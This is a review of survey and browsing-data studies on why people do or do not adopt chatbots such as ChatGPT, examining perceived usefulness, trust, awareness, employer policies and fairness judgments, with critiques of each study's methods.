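Three articles published in 2026 test similar beliefs among people who know chatbots much better. Pitts and Motamedi surveyed undergraduates at a large American public university and kept 229 complete responses out of 293. Nine in ten of the students had used a chatbot. The other two articles examine the use of ChatGPT for health questions in Saudi Arabia. *Public awareness, trust, perceived usefulness, and willingness to use ChatGPT* (Kandasamy, Orayj and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 429 adults in the southern region of Asir between November 2025 and January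 2026. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* (Alzahrani, Almarghalani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 735 adults, mostly from the west of the country, between July and November 2025.

| Survey | Outcome | Linked to the outcome after adjustment | No detectable link after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts and Motamedi | Intention to use a chatbot for learning | Usefulness, enjoyment | Ease, trust, other people's opinions |
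| Kandasamy and colleagues | Willingness to use ChatGPT for health | Awareness, trust and usefulness (one scale), risk, age | Education, gender |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Ever having used ChatGPT for health | Perceptions (mostly of usefulness), age, education, being a student | Attitudes, risks and benefits, knowledge, gender |

Expected usefulness is the only belief that predicts wanting to use ChatGPT in all three surveys, although in Kandasamy and colleagues' survey it is mixed with trust. None of the three included perceived fairness as a separate predictor.

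Among the students, the path coefficient from usefulness to intention was 0.39, compared with 0.25 for enjoyment. The coefficient for ease of use was 0.14, which could be due to chance (p = .069). Pitts and Motamedi suggest that typing a question into a chatbot is so simple that differences in perceived ease no longer matter much. But students who found chatbots easier to use also rated them as more useful, as the technology acceptance model predicts.

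Trust seems to affect intention only through other beliefs. Its direct path to intention was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. But students who trusted chatbots more also found them more useful (a path of 0.428), and usefulness predicted intention (0.385), so this route contributes 0.428 × 0.385, or 0.16. Routes through ease of use bring the total indirect effect to 0.26. These calculations depend on Pitts and Motamedi's assumption that trust makes students see chatbots as more useful. The same data would also fit if students came to trust chatbots because they had found them useful.

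The model explained 70% of the variation in the students' intentions. Based on the effect size that Pitts and Motamedi report (0.108), we calculate that it would still have explained about 67% without usefulness. The other four beliefs largely overlapped with usefulness, together predicting about 81% of its variation. So a student's answers on usefulness predict intention very well, but it is hard to say that usefulness matters rather than trust or enjoyment.

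### Do age and education still matter?

The student survey can't show whether expected usefulness explains differences by age or education, because its respondents were all undergraduates, with an average age of 20. In Alzahrani and colleagues' survey, age and education were both still associated with use after adjusting for perceived usefulness. Before adjustment, the odds of having used ChatGPT for health were 6.7 times as high among people aged 18 to 24 as among those aged 45 and over. After adjusting for perceptions, attitudes, education, employment and other characteristics, they were still 5.4 times as high. Since 41% of the oldest group had used it, an odds ratio of 5.4 corresponds to a rate of roughly 79% among the youngest, close to the 82% observed. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 12.3), but even the low end leaves a clear age gap.

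Adjustment widened the education gap, raising the odds for people with postgraduate education from 2.1 to 2.8 times those of people with a diploma or less. One likely reason is that the lowest education group included students, as in the European figures, and adjusting for age and employment removes much of the distortion this causes.

Perceptions were also strongly related to use. Each extra point on the perceptions scale, which ran from 7 to 35, multiplied the odds of use by 1.19. An increase of one standard deviation (6.4 points) therefore roughly tripled the odds (1.19^6.4 ≈ 3.0).

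Kandasamy and colleagues found no clear difference in willingness to use ChatGPT between education groups, either before or after adjusting for beliefs. People aged 18 to 29 averaged 3.77 on willingness and people aged 50 and over 3.34, a gap of 0.43 points. The younger group also scored 0.62 points higher on awareness and 0.48 higher on beliefs about trust and usefulness. Multiplying these differences by their regression coefficients (0.384 and 0.327) gives 0.24 and 0.16, so awareness and beliefs would account for 0.40 of the 0.43 points.

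This result is inconsistent with the rest of the regression. The published coefficient for age is positive, meaning that older people were more willing than younger people with the same beliefs. If the researchers numbered the four age groups from 1 to 4, this effect would cancel nearly all of the gap they observed. The regression also reportedly explains only 18% of the variation in willingness, which is too low for coefficients as large as those for awareness and trust. At least one of the published numbers is probably wrong, so Alzahrani and colleagues' results are the better guide.

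Neither Saudi sample represents the population, since both teams recruited largely through social media and messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Their outcomes also differ. One study measured past use, which could mean a single question about a vitamin, while the other measured willingness to rely on ChatGPT for health advice. In Alzahrani and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT for health themselves, but half said they were unlikely to recommend it to others for health or medication information.

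### Why surveys may overstate the effect of usefulness

Some of the questions about usefulness and intention are nearly identical. Pitts and Motamedi measured usefulness partly with "An AI chatbot would be of use to me while I am learning" and intention partly with "I would use an AI chatbot while I am learning". A student who agrees with one could hardly disagree with the other. Their trust scale also overlaps with these, since it includes "I could rely on an AI chatbot for assistance while I am learning". A standard check for whether two scales measure different things gave 0.904 for trust and usefulness, just above the usual limit of 0.90.

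One of the seven statements about perceptions in Alzahrani and colleagues' survey was that the respondent had obtained useful health or medication information from ChatGPT. People who had never used ChatGPT for health could not truthfully agree, so this statement automatically links perceptions to past use.

Another weakness is that people answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone who is keen on chatbots may give high marks to every favourable statement without considering each one separately. Suppose this general liking has a correlation of 0.9 with answers about usefulness and with answers about intention. The two sets of answers would then have a correlation of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) even if usefulness had no effect on intention, which is close to the 0.80 that Pitts and Motamedi found.

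People can also start using ChatGPT before they believe it is useful. In Kandasamy and colleagues' survey, people who had already used ChatGPT scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on trust and usefulness than people who had not, and 0.73 higher on willingness. Presumably some of them started because they expected it to be useful, and others found it useful after a friend or teacher got them to try it. A single survey can't separate these two groups. The regression left out past use, so some of the apparent effect of beliefs may reflect the difference between users and non-users.

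Finally, many of these studies rely on students, who have far more reason than most people to want help with essays and exams. Usefulness for learning may predict students' intentions well but be a poor guide to those of retired people. None of the surveys followed up to check whether people who said they would use ChatGPT later did.

### A model that explained 77% of the variation

A very high share of explained variation, such as 70%, can be a warning sign, even though it looks like strong support for a theory. Sallam, Elsayed and colleagues, in *ChatGPT usage and attitudes are driven by perceptions of usefulness*, surveyed 608 university students in the United Arab Emirates in late 2023. Among the 472 who had used ChatGPT, four scales measuring usefulness, habits, risk and ease, and a few background characteristics, explained about 77% of the variation in "usage".

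The trouble is how Sallam and colleagues measured usage. They didn't record how often students used ChatGPT and then see whether beliefs predicted it. Their usage score combines the same 14 statements that make up the four scales, six of them about usefulness, three about habits, three about risk and two about ease. If the score is a simple average of the statements, then

usage = (6 × usefulness + 3 × habits + 3 × risk + 2 × ease) ÷ 14,

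where a higher risk score means less concern. Predicting this total from the four scales is like predicting a pupil's exam mark from the marks for each part of the exam. It should work perfectly, whatever the students think of ChatGPT.

The scales explained 77%, and the missing 23% is probably just the result of rounding. The published coefficients are consistent with a regression in which Sallam and colleagues had first reduced every score to negative, neutral or positive, which discards information.

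Sallam and colleagues conclude that usefulness, ease and risk matter more for usage than demographics. But their method would give that result in almost any group of students, because the four scales that make up the usage score leave no variation for age or sex to explain. Only two or three of the 14 statements are about what students do, such as often using ChatGPT as a source for assignments. A student who considers ChatGPT accurate, safe and easy to use could get a high usage score while hardly ever opening it.

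The other surveys measured intention or use separately, so their results are not automatic in this way. But the more a study's questions about beliefs resemble those about intention, the closer it comes to the same problem.

### Usefulness inferred from browsing before ChatGPT existed

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using web browsing records instead of survey answers. The research company Comscore collected the records from American home computers from 2021 to 2024, with the households' permission. The study estimated how useful ChatGPT would be to each household based on the sites the household visited in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and then checked whether the household had visited ChatGPT by December 2024.

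The usefulness estimate comes from a language model, which listed five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judged whether ChatGPT could do or help with each one. Facebook scored 0 out of 5, Google 3, and Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet 5. A household's score is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored 4 or 5. The average was about 11%.

Households with scores one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. Overall, 16.3% of households had used it on their home computers. Blank and colleagues compared households with the same income, age group and metropolitan area, so differences in these characteristics can't explain the result. They also adjusted for the broad topics of the sites each household visited.

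The browsing was recorded before ChatGPT existed, so using ChatGPT cannot have affected the scores. The households also gave no answers that general enthusiasm could have coloured. This is better evidence that usefulness leads to use than any of the surveys provides.

But the effect is modest. A household one standard deviation above another spent nearly four times as large a share of its time on the high-scoring sites, yet its expected rate of adoption was only 2.5 points higher. Part of the effect may also come from schooling rather than usefulness, since several of the top-scoring sites are for studying and households that use them may have heard about ChatGPT at school. Blank and colleagues did not adjust for education or for whether anyone in the household was a student.

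On the other hand, the scores are crude because two people can use the same website for different things, and this tends to make the estimated effect too small. The records also leave out phones and work computers, so some households counted as non-users will have used ChatGPT elsewhere.

The browsing records are most informative about age. By the end of 2024, 24.1% of households in the youngest of three age groups had used ChatGPT, compared with 10.6% of those in the oldest, a gap of 13.5 points. Their usefulness scores were much closer, at 11.7% and 9.9% of browsing time. Applying the estimated effect to this difference gives about 0.3 points:

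0.019 × ln(11.7 ÷ 9.9) ≈ 0.003.

The rate of adoption rises by an estimated 0.019 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the score. Inferred usefulness therefore explains about 2% of the age gap. Even if the true effect were ten times as large, inferred usefulness would explain only about a quarter of the gap.

This doesn't rule out a larger role for *perceived* usefulness. The browsing records show what ChatGPT could have done for a household, but its members may have expected more or less than that. If older people underestimate how much ChatGPT could help them, perceived usefulness could explain a good deal of the age gap even though the potential benefits are similar. The Saudi results are compatible with this, since people over 50 rated ChatGPT lower on trust and usefulness than people under 30 did. But older people might see the benefits and still not want to change how they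 do things.

### How many people say that chatbots help them?

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that three in ten US adults say chatbots help their productivity, while 5% say chatbots hurt it. About the same shares say chatbots help or hurt how well informed they feel. Opinions on creativity are more divided, with about one in five saying chatbots help it and 11% saying they hurt it.

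If everyone who reports a gain in productivity is among the 49% of adults who use chatbots, then about 61% of users (30 ÷ 49) think chatbots make them more productive. Some of the other 39% probably use them for information or entertainment, which fits Pitts and Motamedi's finding that enjoyment predicts intention separately from usefulness. "Productive" is also narrower than "useful", since a person who asks a chatbot about a rash may find the answer very useful without feeling more productive.

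Difficulty doesn't seem to put many current users off. About a fifth of chatbot users, or one in ten adults, are not too confident or not at all confident in their ability to use them. This fits the weak direct effect of ease of use among the American students. However, people who found chatbots too difficult may have stopped using them, and the half of adults who don't use chatbots did not rate their confidence. Many of these non-users say they are not interested, which may mean that they expect little benefit or have never considered what a chatbot could do for them.

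## Why do some people not use chatbots?

People use a chatbot only if they have heard of one, are able and allowed to use it, want to, and trust it enough to try. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that about half the people they surveyed did not use chatbots. They asked these 2,502 people how much each of five reasons for not using chatbots applied to them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
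|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

The percentages of non-users citing each major reason add up to 191%, so the average non-user has nearly two. Removing one obstacle may change little. For example, a free course would not be enough for someone who doesn't know how to use ChatGPT and also worries about privacy. Gottfried and colleagues do not break these answers down by age or education.

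### Who has not heard of chatbots?

Three in ten Americans aged 65 and over had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with one in twenty under-30s. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that every chatbot user has heard of chatbots.

| Age | Heard a lot | Heard nothing | Use a chatbot | Use among those who have heard of them (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 5% | 66% | 69% |
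| 30–49 | 52% | 7% | 61% | 66% |
| 50–64 | 35% | 11% | 42% | 47% |
| 65+ | 20% | 30% | 23% | 33% |

Leaving out people who had heard nothing about chatbots narrows the 43-point gap in use between the youngest and oldest by only six or seven points. Awareness accounts for more of the income gap. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults, and leaving these people out narrows the gap from 25 points to about 17. Both calculations probably overstate the role of awareness, because they assume that people who have never heard of chatbots would take them up as readily as everyone else.

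Among all US adults, 13% had heard nothing about chatbots, down from 28% in August 2024. If none of these people use chatbots, they make up about a quarter of non-users (13 ÷ 51). The same calculation for people aged 65 and over gives about 39% (30 ÷ 77). Eurostat's figure for the EU, 9% of non-users, may be lower because its survey stops at age 74 and counts only one reason per person.

### Skills, training and employers' rules

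Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots and are extremely or very confident in their ability to do so, compared with about three in ten under-30s. Among chatbot users, the only people who answered the question about confidence, the shares are roughly 26% and 45%. Most of the difference therefore arises because so few older people use chatbots.

Danish research gives more detail on why some people who know about ChatGPT don't use it, though some of the evidence is now old. Humlum and Vestergaard's *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* reports a survey of 18,000 people conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. The respondents worked in 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could speed up at least one task, including journalism, teaching, accounting and software development. The economists sent invitations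 to workers' official digital mailboxes and linked the answers to government records of earnings, wealth and education, so they could check that the respondents resembled other workers in the same occupations.

Almost all of these workers had heard of ChatGPT, and 41% had used it for work. The share ranged from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. Within an occupation, the share was about 0.7 percentage points lower with each additional year of age, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it. Years of schooling and school grades were unrelated to use. This fits the idea that education affects use at work mainly through the jobs people get, although these occupations probably include few people with very little schooling.

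On average, the workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they needed for about a third of their tasks, and those who had never used it were nearly as optimistic as those who had. But when workers thought it could halve the time for a task, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Among those who had never used it, only 3.3% planned to.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a correlation of 0.27 between expected time savings and planned use, far below the 0.76 that Lee and colleagues found between perceived usefulness and intention to use. One likely reason is that Humlum and Vestergaard asked about the time saved on particular tasks, while Lee and colleagues used general statements that people who like ChatGPT tend to agree with.

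Humlum and Vestergaard also asked why workers did not plan to use ChatGPT for tasks it could greatly speed up. The most common answers were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% were afraid of losing their job to ChatGPT or becoming dependent on it. Among workers who expected large time savings, 82% of financial advisers and 35% of software developers faced some obstacle. Restrictions were more common in jobs that involve confidential information. Some journalists and teachers avoided ChatGPT because it made their work less enjoyable.

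Some workers said they needed training before using ChatGPT in their job, although it answers questions in ordinary language. Workers who had tried it were 28% less likely to give this reason, so some of the others may have been reluctant to try it. But 13% of those who had used it and expected large savings still said they needed training.

In an experiment within the survey, Humlum and Vestergaard showed randomly chosen workers experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save them. These workers changed their own estimates, and the change was still there two weeks later, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the technology acceptance model, in which people who come to see a tool as more useful use it more. However, few workers could have taken a course or persuaded their employer to lift a ban within two weeks.

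Employers have since become much more accepting of chatbots. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on a survey of 25,000 workers in the same occupations in November and December 2024. By then, about 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 21% allowed it and only 6% prohibited it. The 6% is not comparable with the earlier 36%, which covers only workers who expected large savings and still did not plan to use ChatGPT, but the researchers also say that outright bans have become rare.

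Workers' use of chatbots depended heavily on their employers. When employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work. The figure was 57% when employers only provided a company chatbot, 69% when they only offered training, 76% when they only encouraged use, and 93% when they did all three. These estimates compare workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation.

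Some employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already keen, so encouragement may not have caused all of the difference. But employers that did and did not encourage chatbots were otherwise similar, and characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. It is also easier to get workers to try a chatbot than to use one regularly. Even with all three measures in place, only 28% of workers used one daily.

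### What help do older people want?

Retired people have no employer to train or encourage them to use chatbots. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi, 2026) surveyed 286 people in England and Scotland with an average age of 73. About a third had early-stage dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline in memory or thinking. Nearly all used web search, but only 14% used generative AI, and the rate was the same for people with and without cognitive impairment.

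Of the 246 people who did not use generative AI, 46% had heard of it but never considered using it, 35% had never heard of it and 15% had never had the chance to use it. Only 3% had tried it and then stopped or disliked it. Most of the non-users (169, or 69%) would consider using it in the future.

Many wanted someone to explain what generative AI could do for them, demonstrate it and let them practise. One suggested free sessions at a library, and others wanted help from a person with time to spare or a recommendation from a friend or relative. In a follow-up discussion, a man with Alzheimer's disease thought the best teachers would be people with an impairment like his own. Another man said he would gladly go to training but might not remember it, which is a reason to offer it early in the illness. Some wanted no help, including one who thought that training an 80-year-old was a waste of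 money better spent on the young.

The 69% is probably too high for older people in general. Rogers and colleagues ran the survey online and recruited respondents through social media, flyers, word of mouth and a service for people interested in dementia research. Of the respondents, 42% had a university degree. The survey itself may also have raised interest, because it included pictures introducing generative AI. One respondent wrote that, having now seen a full explanation, they would look into it.

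### Does "not interested" mean unfamiliar?

Some Americans who say they are not interested in chatbots have never heard of them. About 25% of non-users had heard nothing about chatbots, but they received the same list of reasons as the other non-users. Only 17% of non-users said that lack of interest was not a reason or skipped the question. Even if all of that 17% had heard nothing about chatbots, another 8% or so of non-users had also heard nothing but gave lack of interest as a reason. The true share is probably higher.

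People who have heard of chatbots may still not know what they could use one for. In pilot sessions with 15 people for *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), non-users found it very hard to think of uses. The researchers asked about the biggest difficulties in people's daily lives, because suggesting common uses, such as writing computer code, might have given the impression that these were the correct ones. In later interviews, they played recordings of ChatGPT attempting everyday tasks, such as writing an absence note to a school or planning a grocery list around food restrictions.

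Rogers and colleagues likewise suspect that "no need" can reflect limited understanding. Several of their respondents said they had no need for generative AI and knew little about it. After a short demonstration of ChatGPT, one participant wanted to use it to find information that had been hard to get from Google. But others understood what they were turning down, including one who felt able to read, assess and write things without help.

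*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reported that, of 373 people in Italy who did not use chatbots, 40.5% did not know about them or were unable to use them, and 59.5% preferred not to or saw no use for them. About 70% of the first group wanted help with understanding and using chatbots. In the second group, 32% had no interest in ever using one, which is about a fifth of all the non-users (0.32 × 0.595), so deliberate non-use is often not a final decision. Some of the people who saw no use for chatbots may also have been unable to imagine how they could use them.

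The results also depend on which reasons a survey lists. A questionnaire in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) asks for one main reason for not using chatbots more. Its options include cost, lack of access, physical inability and not needing a chatbot, none of which Pew lists, but not inaccurate answers, which 45% of Pew's non-users call a major reason. Fear of being judged could be more common than Pew's 3% suggests, because people who worry about what others think may not want to admit it.

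Research on acceptance often can't explain why people avoid chatbots because it leaves out non-users. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025) covers 2,257 employees of a consulting firm but asked only the 1,256 who used AI about acceptance, on the grounds that the others had no experience on which to base an answer. This makes the answers better informed, but it excludes the 44% of employees who did not use AI, whose reluctance most needs explaining.

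### How much does distrust matter?

After lack of interest, privacy and accuracy are the most common major reasons for not using chatbots. In the Italian study, non-users wanted guarantees on both, whether or not they knew how to use a chatbot. Some older people in the UK study feared hacking, and others wanted to be sure that generative AI would not make up an answer when it could not find one.

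However, many people who use chatbots have similar worries. In February 2026, 71% of US adults thought that the growing use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 49% used chatbots. At least 20% of adults must have been in both groups (71 + 49 − 100), so at least four in ten chatbot users had this worry.

Use can also grow a great deal without an increase in the public's overall trust. In Denmark, the share of people who had used generative AI privately rose from just under 33% in October 2023 to almost 62% in December 2025, while trust in it hardly changed, according to *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026). Some of the new users may have come to trust AI while other people lost trust in it. Distrust probably matters most to people who expect little benefit from AI, since they have no strong reason to accept the risks.

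*Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a small survey that compared concerns by age and education, found that lack of trust was the most consistent barrier. Younger users were more sceptical of AI's answers, while people in mid-career worried more about their data. People with a university education were more concerned about relying too heavily on AI, losing skills and losing jobs. At least part of the analysis had only about 330 respondents, so differences between small groups are uncertain. Some of these concerns also come from people who use AI, so they are not necessarily reasons for avoiding it. If the differences by education are real, graduates don't use AI more because they have fewer worries about it.

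### Do non-users do what they say they will?

Most American non-users do not expect to start using chatbots soon. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% are not at all likely to use one in the next 12 months and 27% are not too likely. Another 12% are unsure, 16% are somewhat likely and about 5% are very or extremely likely. In the UK study, by contrast, 69% of older non-users would consider using generative AI. The two findings may be compatible, because the UK question set no deadline and a person can be willing to consider a tool without ever trying it.

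American non-users' answers about whether they will start look plausible given how fast use has been growing. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in the year to February 2026, so about 15% of the people who had not used it (10 ÷ 66) took it up, ignoring those who stopped and the change in Pew's wording. If that pace continues, about 15% of non-users will start in the next year, which is between the 5% who say they are very likely to and the 21% who say they are at least somewhat likely to. However, this does not show that the people who expect to start will be the ones who do.

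Circumstances can also change faster than people expect, especially at work. NORC found that the share of Americans who never use AI at their workplace fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025. On balance, more than a fifth of those who had never used AI at work started doing so. NORC links the growth to employers introducing AI tools, and workers are unlikely to have planned to use a tool before they knew their company would buy it.

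Plans for the next two weeks may make non-users seem more reluctant than they are. Among the Danish workers who had never used ChatGPT, only 3.3% planned to use it in that time, even for tasks it could greatly speed up. But if 3.3% of the remaining non-users started every two weeks, 58% of the original group would have started within a year (1 − 0.967^26).

Some surveys of students find a strong link between intending to use ChatGPT and using it. In *Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students*, intention explained 60% of the variation in reported use. But measuring both at the same time does not show that one predicts the other, and the link may just mean that people who already use ChatGPT intend to carry on. In *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, which covers 504 first-year students, intention had a correlation of only 0.24 with the number of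 days on which students used generative AI, and none with how long they used it per day.

Following the same non-users over time would give better evidence. Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a group of Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. According to IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, they had finished collecting data by January 2026 but were still analysing it. The final questionnaire, *AI Trends_Wave6*, asks non-users why they don't use AI, including whether they have found a clear need for it, and whether they would know where to start if someone prompted them to use it. Comparing these answers could show how often people who see no clear need for AI also wouldn't know where to start.

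The study leaves out the most reluctant people. The final questionnaire ends for anyone who neither uses AI nor is open to using it in the next couple of months, so a participant who lost interest during the year would disappear from the data. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes the sample as mainly AI users. The researchers also count the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as AI, so some "users" may never have tried a chatbot. The data could still show which willing non-users later start using AI, but not how many of the Americans who say they are "not at all likely" to use a chatbot will eventually use one.

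## How do judgments of fairness relate to acceptance of AI?

People who consider AI fair tend to be more accepting of it. The link is moderate, and trust rather than fairness may explain some of it, because people who call AI fair usually also call it trustworthy.

People can mean at least three things when they ask whether AI is "fair". One is whether its outputs are unbiased, for example whether a chatbot is even-handed about political parties. Another is whether a decision, such as refusing someone a loan, is just when AI makes it. A third is whether it is fair for a person to use ChatGPT for an essay or a report. A teacher may think ChatGPT's answers are balanced and still object when pupils hand them in. A defendant may want a human judge even if a computer would be less biased.

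Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, distinguish substantive fairness, which is mainly about not discriminating, from distributive fairness, which is about how benefits and burdens are shared. Procedural fairness is about how a decision is reached, including whether people can learn the reasons and challenge it. The researchers add that people may need contact with a human to feel that a decision respects their dignity.

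### Dutch views before ChatGPT

Araujo, Helberger and colleagues asked 958 people in the Netherlands how risky, useful and fair they considered automated decisions (*In AI we trust?*, 2020). Their survey is mainly about whether decisions made by AI are just. The data are probably from 2018 or earlier, since the team published a report on the subject, *Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World*, in September 2018.

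Most people worried about the risks of automated decisions, and opinions were mixed on whether these decisions were useful or fair for society. But when asked about specific decisions in the media, health care and the courts, people often rated AI as highly as human experts, or higher.

Baumann and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that older people are more negative about AI, and that people with more education or more familiarity with AI accept and trust its decisions more. Familiarity is different from tested knowledge. In the studies by Tully and colleagues, people who scored higher on tests of AI knowledge rated AI as more ethical but were less keen to use it.

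Helberger and colleagues, who appear to have used the same survey, found that most respondents expected AI to be fairer than human decision-makers. Respondents' reasons included emotions, AI's reliance on data and calculation, and the programmer's role. Both the judgments and the reasons varied with age and education. This result is consistent with mixed opinions about whether AI is fair, because someone can think AI is not very fair and still think people are less fair.

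### Does perceived fairness predict acceptance of legal AI?

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 members of a German online panel in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask a generative AI tool for legal advice. The two can't agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits of using AI outweigh the risks for each use. The averages were slightly favourable, at 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation.

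Before reading the story, participants rated three statements about AI's recommendations: that they are trustworthy, generally fair and generally unbiased. The average was 2.92 out of 5, just below the midpoint, compared with 3.20 for three similar statements about the German legal system. The AI statements are about its recommendations in general, not whether it is just for AI to settle a court case.

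Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI from 1 (knowing nothing) to 5 (knowing a lot), and the average was 2.93. The table shows how much more favourable people were for each step up in a characteristic, with the others held constant. The standard error, in brackets, measures the uncertainty of each estimate. An estimate at least twice as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

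| Characteristic | AI for legal advice | AI for mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness of AI (per point) | 0.27 (0.06) | 0.31 (0.06) |
| Perceived fairness of the legal system (per point) | 0.06 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| Self-rated AI knowledge (per point) | 0.12 (0.07) | 0.01 (0.07) |
| Use of generative AI (per step in frequency) | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.07 (0.04) |
| Age (per ten years) | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.04) |
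| Medium rather than low education | 0.34 (0.13) | 0.18 (0.13) |
| High rather than low education | 0.20 (0.13) | 0.27 (0.14) |

Perceived fairness of AI was the strongest predictor of acceptance. Someone who rated AI's fairness at 4 would be about half a point more favourable to AI legal advice (2 × 0.27) and 0.6 points more favourable to AI mediation than someone who rated it at 2. Still, all the characteristics in the model together explained only about 11% of the variation in people's answers.

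Self-rated knowledge had no detectable link with either answer, although a modest positive link with legal advice is possible. The model also holds perceived fairness constant, so if knowing more about AI makes people think it is fairer and therefore more acceptable, the estimate for knowledge would not include that effect.

Older people were slightly more favourable to AI legal advice, by about 0.3 points for a 40-year difference in age. This reverses the pattern for chatbot use but fits young Americans' pessimism about AI. The results for education are less consistent. Only the medium-education group clearly differs from the low-education group on legal advice, and only the high-education group does on mediation. The differences between the medium and high groups could be due to chance.

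The fairness result is hard to interpret because one of the three statements is about trust. A person who trusts AI's recommendations will naturally see less risk in AI legal advice, whether or not they have thought about bias. The scale's reliability, 0.87, implies that answers to the three statements correlated at about 0.69 on average, so people hardly distinguished between trustworthy, fair and unbiased. Separate results for "unbiased" would have been a better test of whether fairness matters.

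People's descriptions of the risks suggest that they care about other things besides fairness. For mediation, they most often mentioned errors by the AI, followed by the lack of a human element, such as empathy. Among the benefits, they mentioned saving time and money more often than greater neutrality in decisions. Someone could therefore think AI is unbiased and still not want it to settle their dispute.

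### Do people who think chatbots are fair use them more?

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots specifically in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. They surveyed 123 Americans on Prolific in December 2024. Nearly all the respondents used chatbots, and 87% had used ChatGPT.

The researchers adapted a scale for measuring fairness in organisations into ten statements about chatbots. Eight are about the content of the answers, including whether they are unbiased, accurate, just and honestly explained. These averaged 3.40 out of 5. The other two are about politeness and averaged 3.88. The scale therefore measures whether people think a chatbot's outputs are fair, in a broad sense that includes accuracy.

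Tolsdorf and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort people into three groups by their answers on fairness, trust and risk.

| | Hesitant sceptics | Cautious trusters | Confident adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| Fairness of content (1–5) | 2.68 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| Trust in reliability (1–5) | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Risk of unhelpful or false answers (1–5) | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
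| Use chatbots more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |

People who considered chatbots fairer tended to use them more. After adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics, the odds of being a hesitant sceptic were about a quarter as high for frequent users as for other people. But the sceptics also trusted chatbots less and saw more risk in them, so their lower use may have little to do with fairness. Judgments of fairness correlated with the belief that chatbots act in the user's interest (0.75) and with trust in their reliability (0.71).

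Confident adopters and cautious trusters rated fairness equally, so fairness can't explain why confident adopters used chatbots more often. With so few people, though, that 13-point difference in use could be due to chance.

Using chatbots may also lead people to judge them fair, for instance because users see many sensible answers and few offensive ones. Four in ten people with a low opinion of chatbots' fairness still used them more than once a week. Some may find chatbots useful enough to put up with the faults.

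Older people were less likely to be confident adopters, but the evidence for this is weak (p = .044). There were no detectable differences by education. The sample was too small to detect small or moderate differences reliably, so a moderate education gap in perceived fairness is still possible.

Fairness could also affect intention indirectly. *The public perceptions of algorithmic decision-making systems*, based on a survey of 2,612 Dutch citizens, uses a model in which perceived fairness affects trust and usefulness, and these affect the intention to adopt a system. If that model is right, researchers who hold trust and usefulness constant will find little or no effect of fairness, even if fairness matters a good deal. But the Dutch survey is about automated decision systems, and people may judge a chatbot they choose to use differently from a system that makes decisions about them.

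### Is it fair to use ChatGPT for school?

A student can consider ChatGPT unbiased and still think that using it for an essay is cheating. In early 2024, Ravšelj, Keržič and colleagues surveyed 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories (*Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT*, 2025). The students worried that ChatGPT would encourage cheating and plagiarism, and agreed that AI needs regulation. But they also believed it could help them study more efficiently and get good grades.

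These views are compatible. If ChatGPT raises grades, students who avoid it on principle may fall behind those who use it, so they have a reason to want rules and a reason to use it themselves.

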